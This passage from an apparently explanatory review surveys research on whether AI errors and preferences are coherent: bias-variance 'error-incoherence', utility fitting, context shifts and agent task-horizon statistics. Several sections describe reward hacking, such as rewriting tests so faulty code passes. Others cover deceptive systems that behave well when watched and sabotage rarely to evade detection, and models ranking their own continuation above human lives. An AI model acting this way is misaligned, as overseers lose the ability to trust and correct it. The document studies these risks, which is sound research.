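One of the authors replied that the balance depends on how much weight each experiment gets. Of the three settings in the paper's main chart on scale, two show a robust rise (the survey of people's impressions and a small network trained to optimize) and one, the Qwen3 test, is mixed. This count overstates the support for the thesis, because the Qwen3 test is the only one of the three that tests language models of the kind people use. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They originally claimed that scale "doesn't imply supercoherence", but now claim only that it doesn't imply more coherent errors.

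The author's reply also combines the two main findings to predict that the errors of smarter models will be less consistent overall, because these models will take on longer and more complex tasks, and longer tasks go with less consistent errors. This is possible, but as models improve, questions that were hard become easy, and on easy questions the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent. The prediction's accuracy depends on whether people give models harder tasks as fast as the models improve.

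### A network trained to optimize

The clearest rise with size came from an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether a model becomes good at optimizing before or after it learns what to optimize. They used a simple function of four variables,

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

which describes a valley with its lowest point at b. The matrix A makes the valley 50 times as sharply curved in one direction as in another, so the way down is awkward. A conventional program walked downhill from 20,000 random starting points, taking 4,096 short steps from each. The researchers then trained transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict the program's next step from its current position, with both written as strings of digits. Finally, each network walked on its own for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points and had to continue from wherever its last step had taken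 it.

Here bias is the gap between the lowest point and the networks' average end point, and variance is how widely the end points are spread. The networks always output the most likely digit, so a second run from the same start would have followed the same path. The variance therefore comes from differences between starting points, not from cross-sample variation.

Larger networks ended closer to the bottom, but variance made up a larger share of their remaining error. For example, suppose the walks are one-dimensional and the bottom is at 0. If a small network's walks end at 9 and 11, its squared bias is 100, its variance is 1 and its error-incoherence is about 0.01. If a larger network's walks end at −1 and 1, its bias is zero and its variance is still 1, so its error-incoherence is 1, the highest possible value, even though it is far better at the task. Some of the small networks also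 stopped making progress partway down, which kept their variance low.

The researchers conclude that the networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. RobertM objects that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias that reflects a system's propensities. The small networks miss the bottom because they cannot follow the program, and nothing suggests they are heading anywhere else. One of the researchers finds the distinction confusing and replies that a propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, which a lack of ability can cause.

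Error-incoherence cannot distinguish a systematic mistake from the pursuit of a wrong goal, although the two are different. Suppose one postman keeps delivering a letter to number 17 because he misreads a smudged label, and another does so because he wants his friend there to have it. Their delivery records are identical. If someone supplied a clean label, the first would go to the right house, but the second would still have a reason to go to number 17. Only the second has the kind of wrong goal that the argument for catastrophe requires. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) draws a similar distinction for AI systems that do safety research. A scheming system might sabotage the work, but even without sabotage, research that is hard to check could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice.

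The experiment is also limited because the networks had only one objective to learn. The program always moved towards the same lowest point, so no rival goal fitted the training data equally well. Safety is harder to assess when several goals would produce the same behavior in training. A commenter who defends the paper still considers the result evidence that models learn the right target first, but sees the strength of that evidence as the open question.

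RobertM thinks the results from small networks provide almost no evidence about superintelligent systems. The author replies that machine learning has advanced by finding regular trends in small systems that continue in large ones, and that such trends are a better guide than thought experiments. But the trends with the best record concern total error. The paper also cites an earlier finding that variance can grow with model size before declining, so a rise among small networks might reverse in larger ones.

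### Evidence from later models

Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini were frontier models when Hägele and colleagues did the work in summer 2025. Nobody seems to have published the same measurements for later models, but some newer studies address related questions.

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared repeated runs by agents from 11 families of frontier models. For many tasks, successful runs shared a typical sequence of tool calls. Agents that could do a task sometimes failed because random sampling led them away from that sequence. They departed from it gradually, not because of one early mistake, which fits the idea that variance builds up over a long task. How closely agents followed the sequence varied most on tasks where they sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Where an agent always failed, it tended to take the same wrong path. These consistent failures were common enough to form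 their own category, and the study interprets them as a lack of capability, without appealing to a hidden goal.

Variation between runs can also come from outside the model. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates three possible sources: randomness in the model's sampling and its environment, ambiguous instructions, and differences between the plans an agent adopts. If the treasurer asks the assistant to "tidy up the travel budget", one run might correct the labels and another might cut the spending. A test that accepts only one of these results would count the difference as the model's variance, even though the ambiguous request caused much of it.

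*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven recent models' probability judgments agreed with one another. Under the law of total probability, for example, the chance of a late grant must equal the average of its chances with and without a bank strike, weighted by how likely a strike is. Two frontier models satisfied this law to within about 2 percentage points on average. In every model, answers that broke the law badly had two to five times the error of answers that satisfied it. The study asked most questions only once, so it measures agreement between different judgments and cannot show whether repeated runs agree. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

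### Consistency between runs and within a run

Much of the dispute about the paper concerns its vocabulary. One commenter compares the paper to a pattern that a 1976 essay on AI criticized, in which a researcher defines a technical quantity, names it after something familiar from human minds, and then announces discoveries about the familiar thing. The commenter argues that the share of a model's error that comes from variance has little to do with whether the model reasons incoherently.

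The team largely accepted this criticism. One member suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name, and the researchers changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" in much of the paper. The conference abstract by Hägele and colleagues still states that models become more incoherent the longer they reason, whereas the later version of the paper limits this claim to their failures. In another reply, the team conceded that the blog post had been hasty and in parts sloppy. The revised post does not settle how consistent a model is when it succeeds.

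The team member who suggested the new name also listed things the study had not measured, including how few errors a model makes overall and whether the errors within a single transcript are related. The relation between errors within a transcript matters more for catastrophe than agreement between runs. Suppose researchers let 30 copies of an assistant each manage the same charity's accounts for a year. Twenty-eight do the job properly. One stops paying the bills in March. Another opens a second bank account in January, moves small sums into it every week and disguises them in the ledger until December. The two failures have nothing in common, so nearly all the error is variance. Yet one copy pursued a single wrong goal for a year, and a charity that used only that copy would have lost its money.

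RobertM raises a related objection, asking why anyone should find a model reassuring if its variance is a thousand times its bias. One of the authors answered that this would be a much better position, because any goal the model pursued without being trained to would be inconsistent both across copies and over time. The claim about copies is fair, since copies with different goals would find it harder to work together, and a developer who saw one misbehave could compare it with the others. The claim about time goes beyond the data, because the scores compare the results of separate runs and do not track a goal within a run.

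A commenter gives a better reason to expect inconsistency over time. A system with so little information about its objective that it picks one at random may well pick a different one tomorrow and undo today's work. This seems right for an assistant that starts each session from nothing. It applies less to an agent that reads its own earlier steps, because those records include the goal it picked before.

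### Deliberate variation and deception

Varying one's behavior is sometimes good strategy, as when a poker player bluffs at random. One commenter on RobertM's post objects that the measure would class any such player as highly incoherent, however well she played, and adds that a language model without variety would be nearly useless for creative writing. This objection does little to weaken the paper's own results, because the researchers used only tasks with a fixed target, such as physics questions, where varying the answer has no advantage. But it limits how far the results extend to negotiation, security and other contests, where powerful AI systems could do a great deal of harm.

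RobertM also complains that the paper assumes away deceptive systems, which behave well while people are watching and pursue another goal when they can. One of the authors replied that such a system "maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures" because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That would be true if researchers could test the system 30 times in the situation where it acts on its real goal. On an ordinary test, a deceptive system would try to give correct answers, and its score would reflect only its honest mistakes. It might also misbehave at only one opportunity in a hundred to avoid being caught, and the measure would then count its sabotage as variance, like the rare answer B in the table.

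One of the paper's readers gave the strongest argument that it is relevant to such systems. Some researchers fear that an AI system's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its intended goals do. A system like that would know the best way to achieve its wrong goal and would have little reason to vary its approach, so its failures should look alike. If capable models' failures are mostly scattered, that is some evidence against the fear. RobertM replied that he expects both bias and variance to fall as models improve, has no confident view about which will fall faster, and thinks deceptive systems are possible in either case. Scattered failures are therefore weak evidence against a consistent wrong goal in the situations that researchers test, and weaker evidence about situations where a system could tell that it was not being observed.

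### When the training objective is wrong

A model can be consistently wrong because it fails to do what its training rewarded or because its training rewarded the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues divide bias accordingly:

bias = bias(mesa) + bias(spec)

The first term is the average gap between the model's behavior and its training objective. It is named after the "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that is itself an optimizer and might have a different objective from the one it was trained on. The second term, whose name is short for "specification", is the gap between the training objective and what the developers wanted.

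Suppose the charity's trustees want the assistant to spend £50,000, but the developers train it on staff approval ratings, which are highest when it spends £60,000. An early version spends £63,000 on average. Of its £13,000 bias, £3,000 comes from failing to meet the training objective and £10,000 from an error in the objective itself. If its spending typically varies by £13,000 from one run to another, its error-incoherence is 0.5. A more capable version spends £60,000 on average and varies by only £1,000. Its error-incoherence is 0.01, because almost all of its remaining error is consistent overspending.

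The researchers believe that their own tasks contained no important error in the objective, since everyone wanted correct answers and working code. They worry that when the objective is wrong, this error will come to dominate as other sources of error shrink. They therefore stress reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way that defeats the developers' purpose. For example, a coding agent might rewrite a test so that faulty code passes. If capable models are unlikely to invent a goal and pursue it consistently, the goals that developers train into them by mistake become a larger part of the danger.

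RobertM objects that this shift in priorities depends on the finding about scale, which he rejects. Part of the case for the shift holds without that finding, because a badly chosen objective causes trouble however errors divide between bias and variance. The assumption that a capable model's remaining errors will not include a consistent goal of its own is more doubtful. One of the authors argues that a model trained until its error reached zero would perfectly match and optimize its training goal. But that would be guaranteed only in the situations used in training. The agent that hoarded keys instead of opening chests could have had zero error in training, where keys were scarce.

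## Preferences across contexts in language models

Because a physics question has a right answer, researchers can measure how often a model gets it wrong and how much its errors vary. They can't score a model's choice between saving 100 elephants and receiving $1 million this way, so they check whether its choices are consistent with one another. If the choices are consistent in every context, the model may have a settled set of values, and some of those values could give it the consistent wrong goal that the argument for catastrophe requires.

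### Fitting utilities to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, concluded that large language models have coherent values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders.

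An ordinary utility function cannot represent cross-sample variation because it predicts that the better option always wins. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with an average μ and a spread σ. The chance that a model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

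where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the charity's assistant has these utilities:

| Purchase | μ | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Training course | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Laptop | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Printer | −0.4 | 0.6 |

For the course against the laptop, the number in brackets is 0.8 / 1 = 0.8, so the assistant should pick the course 79 percent of the time. It should pick the laptop over the printer equally often, and the course over the printer 97 percent of the time. If it usually picked the printer over the course instead, its preferences would be circular and no set of numbers would fit all three results. Because the predictions can fail, researchers can test them by fitting the numbers to some of a model's choices and checking how well they predict the rest.

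The predictions became more accurate as models grew. Larger models also gave more decisive answers, and the largest models' preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 percent of randomly sampled sets of three outcomes. The researchers then asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a specific museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

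Some of the fitted values were alarming. To compare quantities of different things, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of N units of each:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Suppose a is 1 for both American and Japanese lives, while b is 0 for American lives and 2.3 for Japanese ones. Saving one Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3, and so does saving ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. This exchange rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life is roughly what the researchers found for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were generally more opposed to futures in which their strong preferences had been reversed.

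These rankings hardly changed when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, relabeled the options or put the questions after a long software task. But none of these changes made the choice part of a different task.

### Broad order and fine order

Trhlik and colleagues made each choice part of another task. In one line before the choice, they told the model that it was, for example, writing a news article, and in a line afterwards they told it to reason within that context before answering. They compared every pair of 50 outcomes 20 times in each of five contexts. Together with a similar experiment on countries, this produced more than 1.2 million choices by five models.

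The order of the 50 outcomes was much the same across contexts. The average correlation between rankings from two contexts was 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But on average across the models, 60.8 percent of outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two contexts.

These two figures are compatible. Suppose that, in a ranking of 50 outcomes, those ranked 1 to 4 swap places with those ranked 5 to 8, those ranked 9 to 12 swap with those ranked 13 to 16, and so on. Forty-eight of the outcomes move four places, but the correlation between the old and new rankings is still 0.96. Trhlik and colleagues measured an average shift of about 2.5 places. A model that prefers saving a life to receiving money in one context is therefore likely to do so in the others, but it may rank two kinds of rescue differently.

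Small shifts in a ranking can matter when the outcomes next to each other are important. Outcomes involving animals, human lives and the model's own continuation moved more between contexts than world events such as nuclear war. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts. A safety test that used only one context could have found either a worrying preference or no problem, depending on the context.

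Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the fine-grained ordering of preferences more directly. They took outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list and wrote seven versions of each, ordered from worst to best, which they call a ladder. A ladder about training a charity's staff might start with a course that teaches them nothing and end with one that greatly improves their work. They discarded ladders whose order was open to dispute, which left 100. They then had the model choose between each version and each of the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair, and recorded how often it picked the version on the ladder.

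A model with coherent preferences should pick a better version at least as often as a worse one. The test of strict monotonicity requires this at every step:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

Here p₁ is how often the worst version beats a given outcome, and p₇ is how often the best version does. The sequence 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90 passes. If the fifth number is 0.48 instead of 0.65, the whole sequence fails, even though 0.48 is only two percentage points below the fourth number.

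On average, 59.5 percent of sequences passed. When choosing between two versions from the same ladder, models picked the better one about 97 percent of the time, so the failures did not come from misjudging which version was better. An assistant that behaved like this might prefer the better course to the worse one, the worse one to a laptop, and the laptop to the better course. Mazeika and colleagues rarely found such cycles in large models. The results probably differ because three outcomes drawn at random from a varied list are usually far apart in value, whereas neighboring versions on a ladder are close together.

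The pass rate understates how orderly the models were. A sequence passes only if all six steps go the right way, so if the steps were independent and each went the right way 92 percent of the time, only about 61 percent of sequences would pass. For about 95 percent of ladders, a version's position on the ladder also helped predict choices that the researchers had held back.

The test can also be too lenient. A model that never picks any version of the course over a laptop scores zero seven times and passes, because its scores never fall. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80.1 percent with reasoning, but its average scores barely rose from the worst version to the best. A separate statistical test found a rising trend in only 58 percent of its comparisons, the lowest share of any model. Its pass rate may therefore be high partly because it was indifferent to the changes between versions,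 at least when it compared them with something else.

### Scale and reasoning

*Utility Engineering* found that coherence increased with scale, but the ladders showed no steady increase. The table gives the share of sequences that passed for the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
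| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full-sized GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, passed 60 percent of the time without reasoning. Developers often train small models to imitate large ones, a process called distillation. The researchers suspect that distillation may make a model's values more coherent. If so, comparing models from one family is a poor way to measure the effect of size alone.

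Reasoning helped every version of GPT-5.4 a great deal, perhaps because it replaced some cached judgments with fresh ones. It made little difference to Opus and Nemotron, and GLM-4.5 did worse with it. The researchers also report that reasoning helped least on the subjects where models were already least coherent, such as religion and personal freedom. The evidence for this last finding is weak, since only one of the 100 ladders concerned religion and three concerned personal freedom.

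Sensitivity to context may even increase with capability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models Trhlik and colleagues tested. A third of its comparisons between contexts showed a significant change in an outcome's rank, compared with 12 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, the least sensitive. But outcomes moved about the same distance on average in both models, 2.6 places for Claude and 2.7 for Llama. Llama's shifts were probably harder to distinguish from chance because its answers were noisier.

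A larger model may give more orderly answers within one context without giving the same answers in every context. *Utility Engineering* mostly measured how orderly answers were when questions were asked in one way, so its finding about scale can be right even if a model has somewhat different preferences when it writes a news article. Five models are too few to show whether the differences between contexts grow with capability.

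### Unstable prices

The models' exchange rates between outcomes changed more across contexts than their rankings of outcomes did. Trhlik and colleagues fixed the utility of "no change" at zero and defined the exchange rate between two outcomes as the ratio of their utilities. Suppose that saving a life has a utility of 3 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 1.5 in a news article, while in a video script the utilities are 3 and 0.6. Saving a life ranks higher in both contexts, but the exchange rate rises from 2 to 5. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. This ratio was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (3.68) and smallest for Llama 3.1 8B (1.69).

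Some of this variation comes from how the ratios are calculated. When an outcome's utility is close to zero, a small change in it greatly changes any ratio that divides by it, which helps explain why one pair in twenty shifted at least 155-fold in Mistral Small 4. Sampling error alone would also make the highest of five estimates exceed the lowest. The researchers measured how rewording and temperature affected their country rankings but not the exchange rates, so it is unclear how much of the 2.47 is due to context.

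In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked for prices in dollars instead of fitting utilities. They gave six models a short description of what a person wants and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms: the most the person would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change before the person was indifferent between it and another.

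A model's estimates of what someone would pay for each of two options should agree with its answer when asked to compare them directly. Suppose a model estimates that a traveler would pay up to $400 for flight A and $450 for flight B, and the tickets cost $350 and $380. Flight A is then $50 below her limit and flight B is $70 below, so B could cost $20 more before she stopped preferring it. If the model answers $60 when asked directly how much more B could cost, no single value for each flight can explain all its answers. An answer of −$15 would also imply that she should book flight A instead of flight B.

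In all six models, the answers differed from what any single set of values would predict by more than chance could explain. With the best-fitting values, the typical error was 2 to 6 percent of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 percent for hotels. Answers to the two kinds of question differed by more than sampling error in 42 to 88 percent of comparisons, depending on the model, but clearly favored different purchases in only one to six of 48 comparisons. Anyone using such a model to choose a flight would usually get the same recommendation from either kind of question, but could not rely on the model's estimate of how much better that flight was.

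Ford and colleagues assume that an extra dollar matters equally whatever a person has already spent, which is false for a traveler with a strict budget. They also have no human results for comparison. People show a similar gap between how they price options and how they choose between them, known as preference reversal, so the models may be no worse than the people they are supposed to stand in for.

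### Patterned shifts and noise

The Thurstonian model treats inconsistency as random, which works for cross-sample variation but can hide context dependence. Suppose the charity's assistant picks the course over the laptop in every memo and the laptop over the course in every chat. A researcher who pooled equal numbers of memos and chats would see an even split and conclude that the assistant was indifferent, although it had a firm preference in each context.

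The country experiment gives the best evidence that context itself has an effect. Trhlik and colleagues asked models which of two countries had, for example, better vibes, cooler people or a higher life expectancy. In Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 tests, compared with 3 of 30 for rewording the question. Changing the sampling temperature made a significant difference in 8 of 150, about as many as expected by chance.

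All five models also shifted in the same directions, towards countries in the Global South when writing a video script and towards the Global North when they received the bare question. Research in this area usually uses the bare question, so earlier studies may have found more bias towards the North than they would have in other contexts. The bare question is itself a context, and the models responded to it with formal, heavily hedged reasoning.

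Models respond in similarly regular ways when they shop. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when a cue associated the purchase with pleasure as when a cue associated it with practical use. People tend to respond the same way. The effect was strongest when the prompt described the purchase as a special treat and weakest when it said the buyer was paying with a gift card rather than from a checking account.

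Noise in the assistant's valuations mostly cancels out over repeated decisions, but a patterned shift does not. If each valuation is off by about £200 at random, the total for 100 purchases is typically off by about £2,000. If memos instead raise every valuation by £200, the total is off by £20,000. The patterned shift is easier to predict and correct, though, since a treasurer who knows about it can subtract £200 from each memo's valuation.

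### Values or guesses about the user

A patterned shift can mean that the model values things differently in different contexts or that it has a different idea of what the user wants. The shopping experiment shows that these can be hard to separate. A buyer who calls a purchase a treat reveals something about what she wants, which a good assistant should take into account. Paying with a gift card reveals much less, because the money buys the same things. The gift-card effect was smaller than the treat effect, but it is better evidence of context dependence in the strict sense.

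In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) suggest an intermediate explanation, that a model holds several competing principles and infers from the context which one applies. They asked models general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then posed concrete cases, such as a self-driving car that can swerve. In both GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the probability of following a given principle differed by more than 35 percentage points on average between the general question and the concrete cases.

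Some of these differences are not contradictions. In one case the car would have to kill two people to save five, and someone who accepts sacrificing one person need not accept sacrificing two. Gu and colleagues also had to start a new chat for each question, because a model tended to stick to its earlier answer when that answer was still in the chat. The principle a model follows may therefore depend partly on what it has already written.

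In the experiments by Trhlik and colleagues, a choice could also reflect what suits the piece of writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked being in debt higher when it was writing a Reddit post, possibly because debt makes a better story; the Reddit context is unlikely to have made the model want debt. The video script required the model to speak as the user, so "you" in the outcomes may have meant the person on camera, in which case the model was answering a question about that person rather than about itself.

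A direct test would be to tell the model what the user wants in every context. The charity's director and treasurer could both ask for the assistant's most accurate estimate of the course's value and add that they will not act on it. If the estimates of £3,000 and £1,200 then converged, the assistant had probably been adjusting its answer to its audience, as the diplomat does. If they still differed, it would be more likely that the assistant itself values the course differently in the two contexts, although it might have ignored the instruction.

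Models can answer inconsistently even when the description of the user is fixed. Ford and colleagues gave six models the same description of the traveler for every question, and the models' estimates of what she would pay were still inconsistent. A model can therefore try to serve one person throughout but do so inconsistently because its picture of her changes with the question.

Why a model expresses a harmful preference matters less for preventing harm than for predicting what the model will do elsewhere. An assistant might rank its own preservation above a human life because it thinks an essay calls for that, but it could still act on the ranking if it were writing a plan instead. A model that adapts to its audience should change its behavior when the audience changes, while a model with a preference of its own might pursue it whoever is asking.

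### Stated preferences and effort

A ranking of outcomes is dangerous only if it affects what a system does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models. The utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94 percent, so the preferences were coherent by the standard of *Utility Engineering*.

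They then gave each model the same writing task twice, framed as a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving people from a named country. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. The tasks were essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Three other models judged which of the two texts was better without seeing the outcomes.

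The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is not significantly different from 50 percent. Neither larger gaps in utility nor letting the models reason before writing an essay made a difference. The models did not produce better work even with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than in a competition with no stated outcome.

The models could have written better texts than they ordinarily did. When the prompt ended by stressing that the competition was important and the work needed to be good, the resulting text beat the ordinary version 76.8 percent of the time. When the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled", the win rate was 61.2 percent. What the sponsor would fund also had some effect. When the outcome was clearly harmful, such as something that developers train models to avoid, the models' texts won only 40.5 percent of the time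 against texts written with no sponsor.

The comparison between 51.2 and 76.8 percent is weaker evidence than it seems, because an appeal for good work is close to an instruction, and models are trained to follow instructions. The appeal also made the texts longer, by about 66 words for the reports on technical failures, and the judges tended to favor longer texts. The higher figure shows that the models had room to improve and that the judges could detect the improvement, but not that models care about winning competitions.

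The lower figure also doesn't show that the models have no preferences. A translator may strongly prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both, because she always does her job properly. Her preference would show if someone asked her where to donate. Some evidence suggests that models are similar. Zhou and Ackerman describe an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

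Games give a model a more direct way to act on a preference, because its moves determine the outcome. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how well preferences fitted to models' answers predicted their moves in the last round of several games, when there were no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would end up with. Errors about the partner's payoff and the environment varied with the game and the model. The preference for own gain is the one most relevant to the fear that AI systems will acquire resources for themselves, so questionnaire answers are poor evidence for or against that fear.

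### What forced choices leave open

A model required to answer "A" or "B" will appear to have a preference even if it has none. *Utility Engineering* partly addresses this problem by presenting the options in both orders and averaging the answers. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders, which averaged to an even split. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000, so answering "A" each time at $3,000 seems to have indicated indifference. The method can therefore detect some cases in which a model has no preference, but not cases in which the same habit of wording or association decides the answer in both orders.

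A good fit is also easier to get when most of the choices are easy. Almost any system that has learned from human writing will rank both curing a disease and receiving a free kayak above a nuclear war. Getting thousands of such pairs right shows that the model has absorbed a common ranking, which it could reproduce without preferring any of the outcomes. The ladder experiment is a better test in this respect because it measures whether a preference extends to new and closely related cases.

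Critics of the coherence claim face the opposite problem, since most of the inconsistencies they find are between options that are close in preference. An AI system that sought money or its own survival above everything else would be no safer if the order of its lower-ranked outcomes changed. The shifts that matter for risk move such an outcome above or below something important, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the school essay, and they are rarer than the 60.8 percent figure suggests.

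Both sides also rely on choices that have no consequences and that a capable model could easily recognize as tests. A system could hide a goal by giving answers that seem harmless, or it could have no goal and answer as a character who has one.

Finally, forced choices measure preferences at a single moment, so they can't show whether a model would keep pursuing a goal over time. *Utility Engineering* reports that when GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, its answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, a pattern that may explain why people break their resolutions. An agent that really discounted the future this way could rank every outcome consistently on any given day and still abandon its plans. To find out whether a model would do this, researchers have to give it a goal and observe its behavior over a long task.

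## Goal persistence over long tasks

A long task gives an agent many chances to make a mistake. How much an occasional mistake matters depends largely on whether the agent can undo it.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose the charity's trustees ask the assistant to build up a reserve. On each of 100 working days, it either pays £100 into the reserve or takes £100 out. Its judgment is poor, so each day it has only a 60 percent chance of paying money in. Its actions would look contradictory from one day to the next, but over the 100 days this slight tendency to save adds £2,000 to the reserve on average, and there is about a 97 percent chance that the reserve ends up larger than it began.

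Now suppose the assistant has to move the charity to a new bank, which takes 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. If the assistant gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it completes the move with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. It is much less likely to succeed than it was with the reserve, even though it is much more reliable at each step.

If the assistant checks each step, always notices a failure and can retry once, a step goes wrong only when both attempts fail, which happens once in 10,000 times. The chance of completing the move then rises to 99 percent. People get some of this checking from deadlines, examinations and colleagues.

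These figures assume that errors are independent, but context dependence can make that assumption false. Suppose the assistant moves money in the right direction 80 percent of the time when its instructions come in memos and 40 percent of the time when they come in chats. The trustees toss a coin to pick one format for all 100 days. The assistant is still right 60 percent of the time on average, but the chance that the reserve grows falls to about 51 percent, because under chat instructions it almost always shrinks. Retries also help less. If half the errors in the bank move come from an outdated list of accounts in the prompt, the second attempt will repeat them, and the chance of success is about 60 percent instead of 99.

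### Success rates and task length

The research organization METR tests how the success of AI agents depends on the length of a task, measured by the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

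A very simple model fits METR's early results about as well as the curve that METR used. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute that a human would need for the task. This is the arithmetic of the bank move with minutes in place of steps. If h is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

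S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes a day's work half the time will complete two days' work a quarter of the time. It will succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time, and 99 percent of the time on tasks about one seventieth as long. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, succeeded 50 percent of the time on 59-minute tasks and 80 percent of the time on 15-minute tasks, a ratio closer to a quarter than a third.

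Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which under a constant risk of failure would mean less than half a percent at 12 hours. In fact they still succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. (Ord's essay puts the prediction for 12 hours at 6.25 percent, but that is what the model implies for 6 hours.)

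In February 2026 Ord changed his mind about the constant risk. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp( −(t/s)^k )

Here s sets the time scale, and k determines how the risk of failure changes during the task. The risk is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is smaller. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports that k is about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. For an agent and a person with the same 50 percent horizon, the formula gives these chances of success:

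| Task length | Constant risk | AI agent (k = 0.6) | Human (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice as long | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Eight times as long | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that we cannot infer from a curve of this kind that agents become steadier the longer they work, because the curve compares different tasks. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent completes 93 percent of the easy one-hour tasks and 25 percent of the hard ones, or 59 percent overall. For two-hour tasks, the figures are 87, 6 and 47 percent. If all tasks shared one constant risk, the overall figure for two-hour tasks would be 35 percent, so the curve falls more slowly than a constant risk would predict, even though the risk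 is constant within every task.

Repeated runs can help show whether an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is constant, doing a one-hour task twice is as risky as doing a similar two-hour task once. If two runs of the shorter task both succeed more often than one run of the longer task does, the later part of the long task must be riskier than the earlier part. Zhao found this pattern for five frontier models in the older version of METR's task set, but in the newer version the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. The pattern would also appear if human time were only a loose guide to how hard a task is for an AI, so it remains open whether agents become more or less reliable as a task goes on.

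Many failures recur across repeated runs. Zhao cites a finding that in 83 percent of METR's sets of runs, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time, compared with about 60 percent if the runs had been independent. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never succeeded on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it completed the mixed tasks half the time, two thirds of its failures were on tasks it never completed. These failures look more like inability than lapses of attention, although runs launched together may also have the same result because they share the same faulty equipment.

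### Mistakes in the record

The arithmetic of long tasks is usually a reason for pessimism about AI agents. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that it works in the other direction too. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and cannot correct mistakes, the number of steps it can complete half the time is
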